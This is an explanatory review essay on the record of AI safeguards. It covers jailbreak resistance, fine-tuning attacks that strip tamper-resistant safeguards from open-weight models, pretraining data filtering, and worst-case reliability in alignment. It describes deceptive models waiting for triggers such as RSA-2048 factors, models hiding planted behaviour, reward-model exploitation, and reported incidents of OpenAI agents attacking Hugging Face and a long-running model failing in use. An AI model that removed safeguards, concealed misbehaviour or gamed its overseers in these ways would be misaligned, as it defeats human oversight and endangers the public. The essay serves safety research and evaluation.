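Mythos 5 relies on a different safeguard, limiting who can use it. After the suspension, it returned first to a set of US organisations that the government had approved. Restricting access protects against outsiders even if every text filter fails, and it lets defenders use abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous to offer publicly. It also excludes most legitimate users, and it works only if the developer knows who its users are. In June, Anthropic did not know enough about its users to separate them by nationality.

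### Scoring the claims

Sharma and colleagues concluded in January 2025 that defending against universal jailbreaks with acceptable overhead "is tractable". Later results partly support this. Overhead has fallen well below that of their own system, and the 2026 version has a low refusal rate and has undergone a long human test. But if "defending" means preventing universal jailbreaks, the claim was wrong for the first generation, since a member of the public and AISI each produced one.

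The implicit forecast for the final 2026 design, that attackers will not find a universal jailbreak without great effort, is undecided. The bounty results support it, but the footnote about the previous design is a reason for caution. Anthropic was more careful about Fable 5, predicting that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. That prediction has no deadline and is also undecided. Outside testers, including AISI, had found none at launch after thousands of hours of combined work, and Anthropic still knew of none on 30 June. The more immediate aim, that any jailbreak should be narrow or require substantial resources, is consistent with the Amazon report as Anthropic describes it.

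On a favourable reading of this record, attacks have become harder. An attack that once took minutes using a publicly known trick can now take hours of expert work, or months of research followed by a search that account monitoring could interrupt. This may be enough to prevent misuse by someone who has little skill and has to avoid being banned.

On the less favourable reading, the protection is narrow and may not last. Seven hours is one working day for an expert, and once an expert shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. The protection is also strongest in biology, while attackers can break the same model's safeguards on other subjects within minutes. Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different attackers, but the favourable one depends heavily on how quickly a company detects and blocks a shared jailbreak.

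Even temporary protection can be useful. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers gaining cheap access to it, which governments and companies can use to prepare. The length of this buffer also depends on other developers, because a safeguard on one company's model can't delay someone who can get the same help from an unguarded one. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, which makes such alternatives easier to produce.

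## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning of open-weight models

Classifiers, account bans and access limits work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead release open-weight models, publishing the parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, and they can't recall the downloaded copies. Users can delete any filter that comes with the model, and nobody monitors what they type. They can also change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

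Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard durable if changing the weights can't remove it, or can do so only with much more difficulty than usual. Rando and colleagues count building such safeguards among the problems that have become harder to solve. Some researchers hoped to make removal impossible, and others only to make it expensive.

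### How little it takes to remove refusals

Several teams showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can remove a chat model's refusal training in a few steps, each of which updates the weights once on a small batch of examples. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), a talk about a paper of the same name, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety recalled that Meta's Llama 2 resisted hostile prompts quite well, but he thought people had stripped its safeguards within a week of its release. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so users may remove them by accident. Companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model face a similar problem.

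In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. Refusal training is itself fine-tuning, so it would leave harmful abilities in place, which would explain why a little more training exposes them again. To resist fine-tuning, a safeguard would have to change the underlying abilities.

### Making a harmful task hard to learn

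In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed training a model so that fine-tuning it for a harmful task would be no easier than training a new model from scratch. They presented this as a way to raise attackers' costs and warned against overconfidence, since attackers would probably learn to overcome some of the techniques.

The researchers tried to stop BERT-tiny, a very small language model, from learning to infer people's gender from professional biographies, while keeping its ability to identify their professions. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model learned to infer gender from ten examples. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the model so that it would do badly at inferring gender afterwards. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough to resist attacks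 of up to 1,000 steps. Attackers who searched through 50 combinations of settings did about as well with the protected model as with a random one.

Domenic Rosati and colleagues tried a different defence on chat models in *Representation Noising* (2024). According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), their training aims to make the model worse at predicting harmful text, preserve its performance on harmless tasks, and push the activations that harmful text produces towards random noise. If those activations contained no information about the text, an attacker would have little left to recover. Rosati and colleagues reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that attacks with large enough updates could break the defence.

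### Training against simulated tampering

The boldest claim came from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They announced safeguards that attackers could not remove "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They concluded that tamper resistance was "a tractable problem". Their method, called TAR, extends adversarial training from changed inputs to changed weights. It looks for weights θ that minimise

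a × E[T(attack(θ))] + b × R(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and E is the average over different attacks. T is low if the attacked model still does badly on the forbidden subject. R is low if the model still does well on everything else before any attack. The constants a and b set how much each aim counts.

Before this training starts, the team applies an initial safeguard that scrambles the model's activations for text on the forbidden subject. The model then fails a test of the subject, but an attacker can easily undo the safeguard. The main training runs for 750 rounds. In each round, the program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and calculates at intervals which changes to the attacked weights would lower T. It then restores the weights from before the attack and applies those changes to them, along with changes that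 lower R. The next round starts from the updated model. In total, the program simulates about 48,000 attack steps.

TAR applies changes calculated at one set of weights to another, an approximation that in effect treats the attack as adding a fixed amount to the weights, whatever their starting values. An exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the starting weights affects every later attack step, which takes far too much computation for a model with billions of parameters.

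The choice of T mattered a great deal. When the team chose T to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply during the first few attack steps, but the loss stayed low at later ones. They therefore maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. In one 1,000-step attack on the finished model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. A loss of 7 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.09%. The same attack broke an earlier safeguard in under 20 steps.

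The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that cover expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons without asking for the dangerous details. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. With TAR, it answered 28.1% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

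### The same attacks with a different shuffle

Qi and colleagues tested representation noising and TAR on models that the designers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack that the designers had claimed these safeguards could resist. Fine-tuning software usually shuffles the training examples into an order determined by a number called the random seed, but the published tests of representation noising had used one fixed order. Qi and colleagues' first change was to turn shuffling on and run each attack with five seeds. At two of the three update sizes they tried, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

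TAR had the same weakness. Its designers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. When each attack was run with five random seeds, all three reached more than 60% in their best run. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the original tests were accurate for the runs they covered. But an attacker can keep the best of several runs. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average to get a success, which is little extra work.

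Small changes to the training software and settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues traced this to the first few steps, where TAR made the updates so large that they probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. Making those updates smaller avoided the problem. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their entropy objective to protect the model throughout an attack, but the protection evidently still depended heavily on the first steps.

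The models also still had the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning the noised model on only 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. TAR's biology scores largely recovered after training on text from outside the forbidden subject. That text couldn't have supplied the forbidden knowledge, so the model must have kept it. Without any fine-tuning, an early TAR model's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

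TAR also damaged the model's other abilities much more than the original tests had shown. The table shows Qi and colleagues' results for the unprotected model and two released versions of TAR.

| Test | Unprotected | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
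| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The last row covers general harmful requests, which this version of TAR was not designed to block. Training with it appears to have weakened the model's existing refusals. The second model no longer revealed its knowledge in the chat format, but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

Qi and colleagues also objected to how Tamirisa and colleagues summarised their results. The main table averaged over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations of one method on the same biology data. Two attacks used a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters, and these largely broke the defence. If two of 28 attacks restored accuracy to 70% and the others left it at 28%, the average would be 31%. The defence would look successful, but an attacker would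 use one of the two attacks that work.

### The designers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper and acknowledged two errors. The data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities had contained a lot of material on the forbidden subject, which explained the failure in the chat format. A bug in the training software had also replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented their examples in orders already used in training the defence, which made the test easier than intended.

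After correcting both errors, they confirmed that the outcome of 1,000-step attacks varied with the order of the examples, but found that TAR consistently resisted nearly all their attacks for 500 steps. Across 26 attacks, TAR held accuracy on the biology questions to an average of 35.2%, compared with 61.3% to 66.0% for four other methods. This is a real advantage, although the average doesn't show how well the strongest attacks worked. The three versions of the safeguard lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. TAR improved refusals only slightly. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

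The revision also includes some evidence that patching works. When the team added one troublesome type of attack to the training, accuracy after attacks of that type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell by almost ten points. Adversarial training of Go programs had similarly protected them well against familiar attacks but much less against new ones.

Qi and colleagues accepted that both methods might still make attacks harder in some cases, and that improved versions might do better. They recommended that claims about safeguards resemble those made for safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer can decide whether that is enough.

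### Leaving the knowledge out

If later training only hides what a model has learned, a developer might do better never to train it on dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering such material out of the text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier identifies which of the flagged documents actually concern the unwanted subject. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The team also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and removes every flagged document,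 about 8% of the total, including much harmless science.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests outside biology. Choosing the longest answer was right for 46% of the WMDP questions used to measure biological knowledge, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a test in which the model judges each answer separately and can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test.

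O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same kind of biology papers that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas attackers could consistently undo earlier methods within several hundred steps, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore any of the filtered models' biological knowledge, which is good evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breakers, the defence that diverts harmful internal states, and representation noising and TAR had failed an equivalent test.

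The filtered models were less resistant to changes to their internal activations. These changes raised their scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the other test. The team suspected that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than biology. The comparison left out TAR, which the team considered too delicate and computationally expensive.

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, so a model that repeats it adds little.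 This argument is weaker for a more capable model, which might explain the passage to a novice or combine it with others.

They also added misleading biology documents to the last stage of pretraining, to replace the missing knowledge with false information. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores. The fake documents may have taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

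Filtering works best against dangers that depend on specialised facts. It wouldn't stop a model from learning to write a threatening letter, for example. Developers also can't apply it to a finished model, so they have to decide what to remove before an expensive training run. The experiment used models far less capable than the leading ones, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who did so had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

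### Testing as if the safeguard will fail

Work from 2026 has been discouraging for safeguards added after pretraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) claims to establish fundamental limits on defences that try to slow an attacker's fine-tuning, and recommends that researchers look instead at cryptographic methods and changes to model design. These limits don't apply to every possible safeguard, and filtering works differently.

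Fine-tuning may also be the wrong test to rely on. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that someone running a model at home may not need to change its weights, since they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. The paper therefore tests tampering that involves no training on three open-weight models, including one with safety measures built into pretraining and one with a self-destructing safeguard. A safeguard that passed every fine-tuning test could still fail these tests, much as image classifiers trained against one kind of change were not guaranteed to resist another.

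A developer can avoid relying on safeguards by assuming that someone will remove them. Before release, its staff fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, then measure its capabilities. If this version gives attackers little more than they could already get from other models, releasing the weights adds little risk even without safeguards. OpenAI examined this risk for its open-weight gpt-oss models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

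A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that developers of leading open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards. It noted that Meta generally did not publish numerical estimates of dangerous abilities for its Llama models. The toolkit provides software for testing a model before and after removing its safeguards.

The staff may not find the best attack, and outsiders can keep improving a published model for years with better data and methods than the developer had. The result is therefore a lower limit on what the model could eventually do, and the developer has to leave a margin for later improvements.

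### Permanent and expensive protection

The forecast that developers could build a permanent safeguard into open weights has failed so far. A literally permanent safeguard is impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power can train any missing ability into a model. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited resources and wrote that tamper resistance "can eventually be circumvented". But their more specific claim, that attackers could not remove the safeguard in thousands of fine-tuning steps, also failed. Attacks of 1,000 steps, using settings from their own paper, recovered most of the accuracy that the safeguard had removed. The revised claim about 500 steps has held up better, except against some kinds of fine-tuning that use less computing power.

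The weaker forecast, that developers could make safeguards difficult to remove, has proved partly right. Representation noising and TAR made removal more work for some attackers, but often by no more than a few extra runs. Filtering did much better. It increased the number of steps a model could resist more than tenfold, with no measured loss of ability outside biology. That figure comes from attacks by the filter's designers, and published defences have often done worse when outsiders attacked them.

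The longest attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two high-end AI chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. It used roughly 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Resisting this attack is a clear improvement on safeguards that fail within minutes, but it is little evidence that the models would withstand an attacker with $100,000 and a good collection of biology papers.

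Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because that person can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download for free. Making removal harder therefore protects best when few people are able to do it. As with hosted models, this protection does little if an unprotected model of similar ability is available.

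## What the record means for alignment plans that need worst-case reliability

Refusal training, classifiers and tamper-resistant weights protect a model against people who want to misuse it. Some plans for aligning advanced AI need similar reliability even when nobody is attacking, because a powerful system could do lasting damage on its own. Daniel Ziegler, following Paul Christiano, divided alignment into two problems in an AXRP interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The first is oversight, because developers often can't tell whether an action was good and so can't give a useful training signal. The second is that even a well-supervised system might, very rarely, do something catastrophic.

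Ziegler and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if no single action in it can be catastrophic. Good average performance is enough in a low-stakes setting, but in a high-stakes one the system also has to avoid its worst failures. Both settings involve robustness, since both the overseer and the system it supervises can have exploitable errors.

### Failure rates over many actions

If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it acts, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 actions is

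1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Keeping that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in a million. Over a billion actions, it would require one in 100 billion, or eleven nines, which is near the lower end of the ten to thirty nines that Christiano had in mind for Redwood's project. Systems that work unsupervised for longer take more actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted.

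Failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because copies of a model share weights and tend to share weaknesses. Suppose that 10,000 copies each act once a day, and that on one day in 10,000 a piece of news makes all of them fail. The average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of any failure on a given day is now only 0.01%, and when a failure does occur, all 10,000 copies fail at once. The average also doesn't predict how often a model will fail when an adversary can choose the input.

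Testing can't easily establish such low rates. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considered a developer who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then observes m acceptable actions and no failures in training. If the actions after release come from exactly the same distribution, the chance of at least one failure in the next n actions is

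n/(m + n + 1).

A model that takes a million acceptable actions in training therefore still has about a 1% risk of taking an unacceptable one over 10,000 actions after release, and a 50% risk over a million. Reducing the risk over a million actions to one in a million would take about a trillion tests. Hubinger added that the assumption of identical distributions in training and use is hard to satisfy, because it seems to require that nothing distinguishes the two.

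### Searching for catastrophes in advance

Christiano wrote in 2018 that the difficulty of ensuring good worst-case behaviour was one of the most likely reasons that aligning machine learning systems might prove impossible. He was still hopeful, and one method he proposed was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour and the system is trained on them until the adversary finds no more.

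The plan fails if the search for failures ends too early. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would then find about two dozen failures, and a thousand years would find only about ten more. The world is far more varied than any training process, so it could easily produce a failure that the adversary never reached. Redwood tested this plan on a small scale with an injury classifier, and its researchers were still finding blatant failures after three rounds of attacks.

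Christiano wanted worst-case guarantees only against malign failures, in which a system keeps acting competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought these were rarer than benign failures, in which a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, and perhaps easier to detect from inside the model. This weakens the analogy with image classifiers, because a network that mistakes a cat for a dog has failed benignly. But he also warned that the distinction can break down. If a system searches for the plan that scores highest on a slightly mistaken model of what people want, its skill makes the mistake more harmful.

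An adversary can't produce some of the inputs that matter. Hubinger gives an example, which he credits to Christiano, involving RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. A deceptive model, one that behaves well in training in order to do something else later, could wait to misbehave until those factors appear in its input. The adversary would have to factorise the number to trigger this, while the model only has to multiply the factors to check them. If somebody publishes the factors, the model will encounter them in use. The date could be a simpler trigger, since training data come from the past.

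Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe a situation without constructing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, typically a strengthened version of the model working with people, then estimates how likely the situation is to arise in use, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. Training penalises the model according to the product of these two probabilities. If the overseer estimates them at 1% and 90%, the estimated risk is 0.9%. Unacceptable behaviour is defined narrowly and excludes honest mistakes and doing nothing useful.

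This plan fails if the overseer overlooks even one situation in which the model would behave badly, because the penalty is then close to zero and training leaves the behaviour in place. The overseer can't check its estimate by running the model on the input, because nobody has the input. It has to work from the model's internals, and Hubinger wrote that success would probably depend on how well the tools for reading them withstand attempts at deception. The plan therefore avoids having to construct every dangerous input, but it still requires robust tools and a robust overseer.

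A deceptive model that could not tell training from use might still misbehave at random. Hubinger worked out the rate of misbehaviour that would give it the best chance of getting through training and then misbehaving at least once afterwards. If the model took equal numbers of actions before and after release, this rate would give it a 50% chance of misbehaving after release, almost exactly the same as the formula for accidental failures gives. In 2024 Hubinger and other researchers found that adversarial training meant to remove a behaviour they had planted in a model can instead teach the model to hide it.

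### Guarantees about the real world

A proof would avoid the need to search for failures. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general design for AI with formal safety guarantees. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within that world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than absolute certainty.

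The proof covers every situation in the world model, however unusual, so an overlooked input can defeat the plan only if the world model or the specification is incomplete. If the world model leaves out a way for the system to affect people, or the specification leaves out a kind of harm, the proof will be correct but will not cover what was left out. Certificates for image classifiers have the same limit, because a proof about small pixel changes does not cover an attack that uses a sticker.

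Christiano saw two obstacles to verification, the complexity of the systems and the difficulty of specification, and thought specification was the harder one. He suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification, which works only if that model is reliable. Anthropic concluded in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. That seems right for a general-purpose assistant, whose possible harms nobody can list. Such a guarantee is much more plausible for a system with a narrow task, such as controlling a machine, in a setting that engineers already model well.

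### An overseer that training can exploit

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI argued that training a system to satisfy a learned reward model, such as the preference model behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant, is inherently adversarial. Training rewards any answer that scores well, including one that scores well only because the reward model misjudges it.

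Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, giving it a higher score than any good answer. A single answer chosen at random will be such an error 0.01% of the time. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 1%. With 10,000 answers it is 63%, the same figure as for 10,000 independent actions, because an error is always selected if there is one. Reinforcement learning can go further, since it makes the system more likely to produce whatever scored well before, including the overrated answers that defeat this plan.

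Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for the human judge and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers against an imitation, both scores rose at first. With further optimisation, the imitation's score kept rising but the stand-in's fell. Larger imitations, trained on more judgements, held up better. The experiment supports the argument well, although its "true" score also came from a reward model.

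Gleave and colleagues also report that reward models for language systems assign high scores to some gibberish, even when developers keep retraining them on new answers. Developers therefore penalize the system for moving too far from the original model, which limits how much it can exploit these errors but also how much it can improve. Human overseers make mistakes too. In one case, human judges approved a robot that had learned only to appear to grasp an object.

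The group rated several types of alignment plan on how capable the main system would be of exploiting the AI helper that trains or checks it, and how much incentive it would have to do so.

| Plan | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
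| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, amplified by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The group acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but the pattern follows from the argument. Risk is highest where training optimizes for the helper's verdict. Scalable oversight makes it harder to trick a human judge but doesn't help against an answer that fools both the human and the AI assistant.

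The group also estimated when researchers would solve robustness, in the modest sense that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20% chance to a solution before transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did), 45% to a solution afterwards and 35% to no solution. On these figures, there is an 80% chance that developers will have to align the first transformative systems using helpers that those systems can exploit. The forecast is still unresolved, and the outcome of no solution could never be confirmed by a fixed date.

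### Objections to the argument

One objection is that many models may have no tendency to search for attacks on their overseer. This matters little when the overseer provides the training signal, because the training algorithm searches for them whatever the model's aims are. The objection is much stronger for imitation, where training only rewards matching the examples, although imitation also limits a system to roughly human performance. It is also strong when the overseer only checks the model once, at the end of training.

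However, such a check is rarely used only once. Gleave and colleagues expect companies to adjust an expensive model that fails and test it again. If a check misses a misaligned model 5% of the time, and each new version is still misaligned, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%, assuming independent results. Repeated testing then selects for misaligned models that the check misses, even if none of them was trying to evade it.

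Developers can also retrain after a failure. Gleave and colleagues suggest periodically returning the main system to an earlier version and continuing its training with a corrected overseer. The overseer would then only have to avoid being exploited repeatedly in the same way, which is much easier than never being exploited at all. This works if people notice the failure and can repair the damage.

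OpenAI's experience in 2026 met both conditions. During limited internal use, its long-running model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, changed the training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause but objected to relying on such repairs. He thought that finding failures in use can work if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but that patching each symptom leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". The Go programs partly support his objection, since they learned to beat each known attack and then lost to new ones. But a long-running assistant's failures may have fewer separate causes than a Go program's, and OpenAI's account doesn't establish how many remain.

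The record on jailbreaks is also imperfect evidence about overseers because an outside attacker has more freedom than a model does. A person attacking a chatbot can type anything, study the replies and share what works. A model can affect its overseer only through its own behaviour, may know little about the checks it faces, and usually can't read the overseer's parameters. Developers can preserve the overseer's advantage by keeping the main system away from any helper that isn't needed for training. The jailbreak record is most relevant where the overseer is a language model judging text and training gives the model a very large number of scored attempts.

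The most practically useful objection is that many plans can survive some failures. Gleave and colleagues imagine a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for circling the block when certain stickers are on the road signs, and −10 for crashing. Someone who places the stickers can exploit the reward model, but the worst result is that the passenger's time is wasted, because crashing still gets the lowest reward.

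The risk of catastrophe is much lower if a plan can tolerate even one failure. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least two failures in 10,000 independent actions is 26%, and the chance of at least five is 0.4%. The chance of two in a row is about 0.01%. Hubinger's own model also gives much better guarantees when a catastrophe requires several failures. These figures again assume independence, so they are too optimistic if one weakness can cause a series of failures.

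Gleave and colleagues therefore preferred what they call fault-tolerant alignment to further work on robustness. This approach limits what any one component can do and uses several helpers of different kinds, so that at least one is likely to raise an alarm. A core of the system must still be trustworthy, but a small core is easier to secure than a whole system.

### Safety cases

Companies and governments increasingly discuss these questions in terms of safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under this definition, a safety case need not promise perfect reliability, but it must specify how much risk is acceptable and where the system will operate.

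In its 2024 sketches of such arguments, Anthropic wrote that they should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. Behavioural tests alone could hardly support a very low bound. In Hubinger's model, even a million tests without a failure leave a 1% risk of failure over 10,000 actions. The argument therefore also needs other evidence, for example that the system lacks a dangerous ability or can't reach anything it could damage.

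Stating the context is difficult for general-purpose systems. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. An unlisted use weakens a safety case much as an attack outside the threat model weakens a robustness certificate.

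On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI extended the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

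Several of OpenAI's guidelines address models exploiting their overseers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends removing tasks that reward unintended shortcuts and penalising models that exploit their test environments. It also recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders scored the reasoning, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would lose a way of detecting bad intentions. Developers would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which training must stop.

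Other guidelines assume that alignment training will sometimes fail. They include stronger isolation, records that agents can't alter and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the research environment. This approach fits the record on robustness much better than a plan that depends on a model never failing, although the search for ways out can miss one, as any adversarial search can.

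A model is also easiest to isolate during training. OpenAI expects to rely more on alignment and system-level controls as it gives a model wider access, which is when strangers begin to choose the model's inputs.
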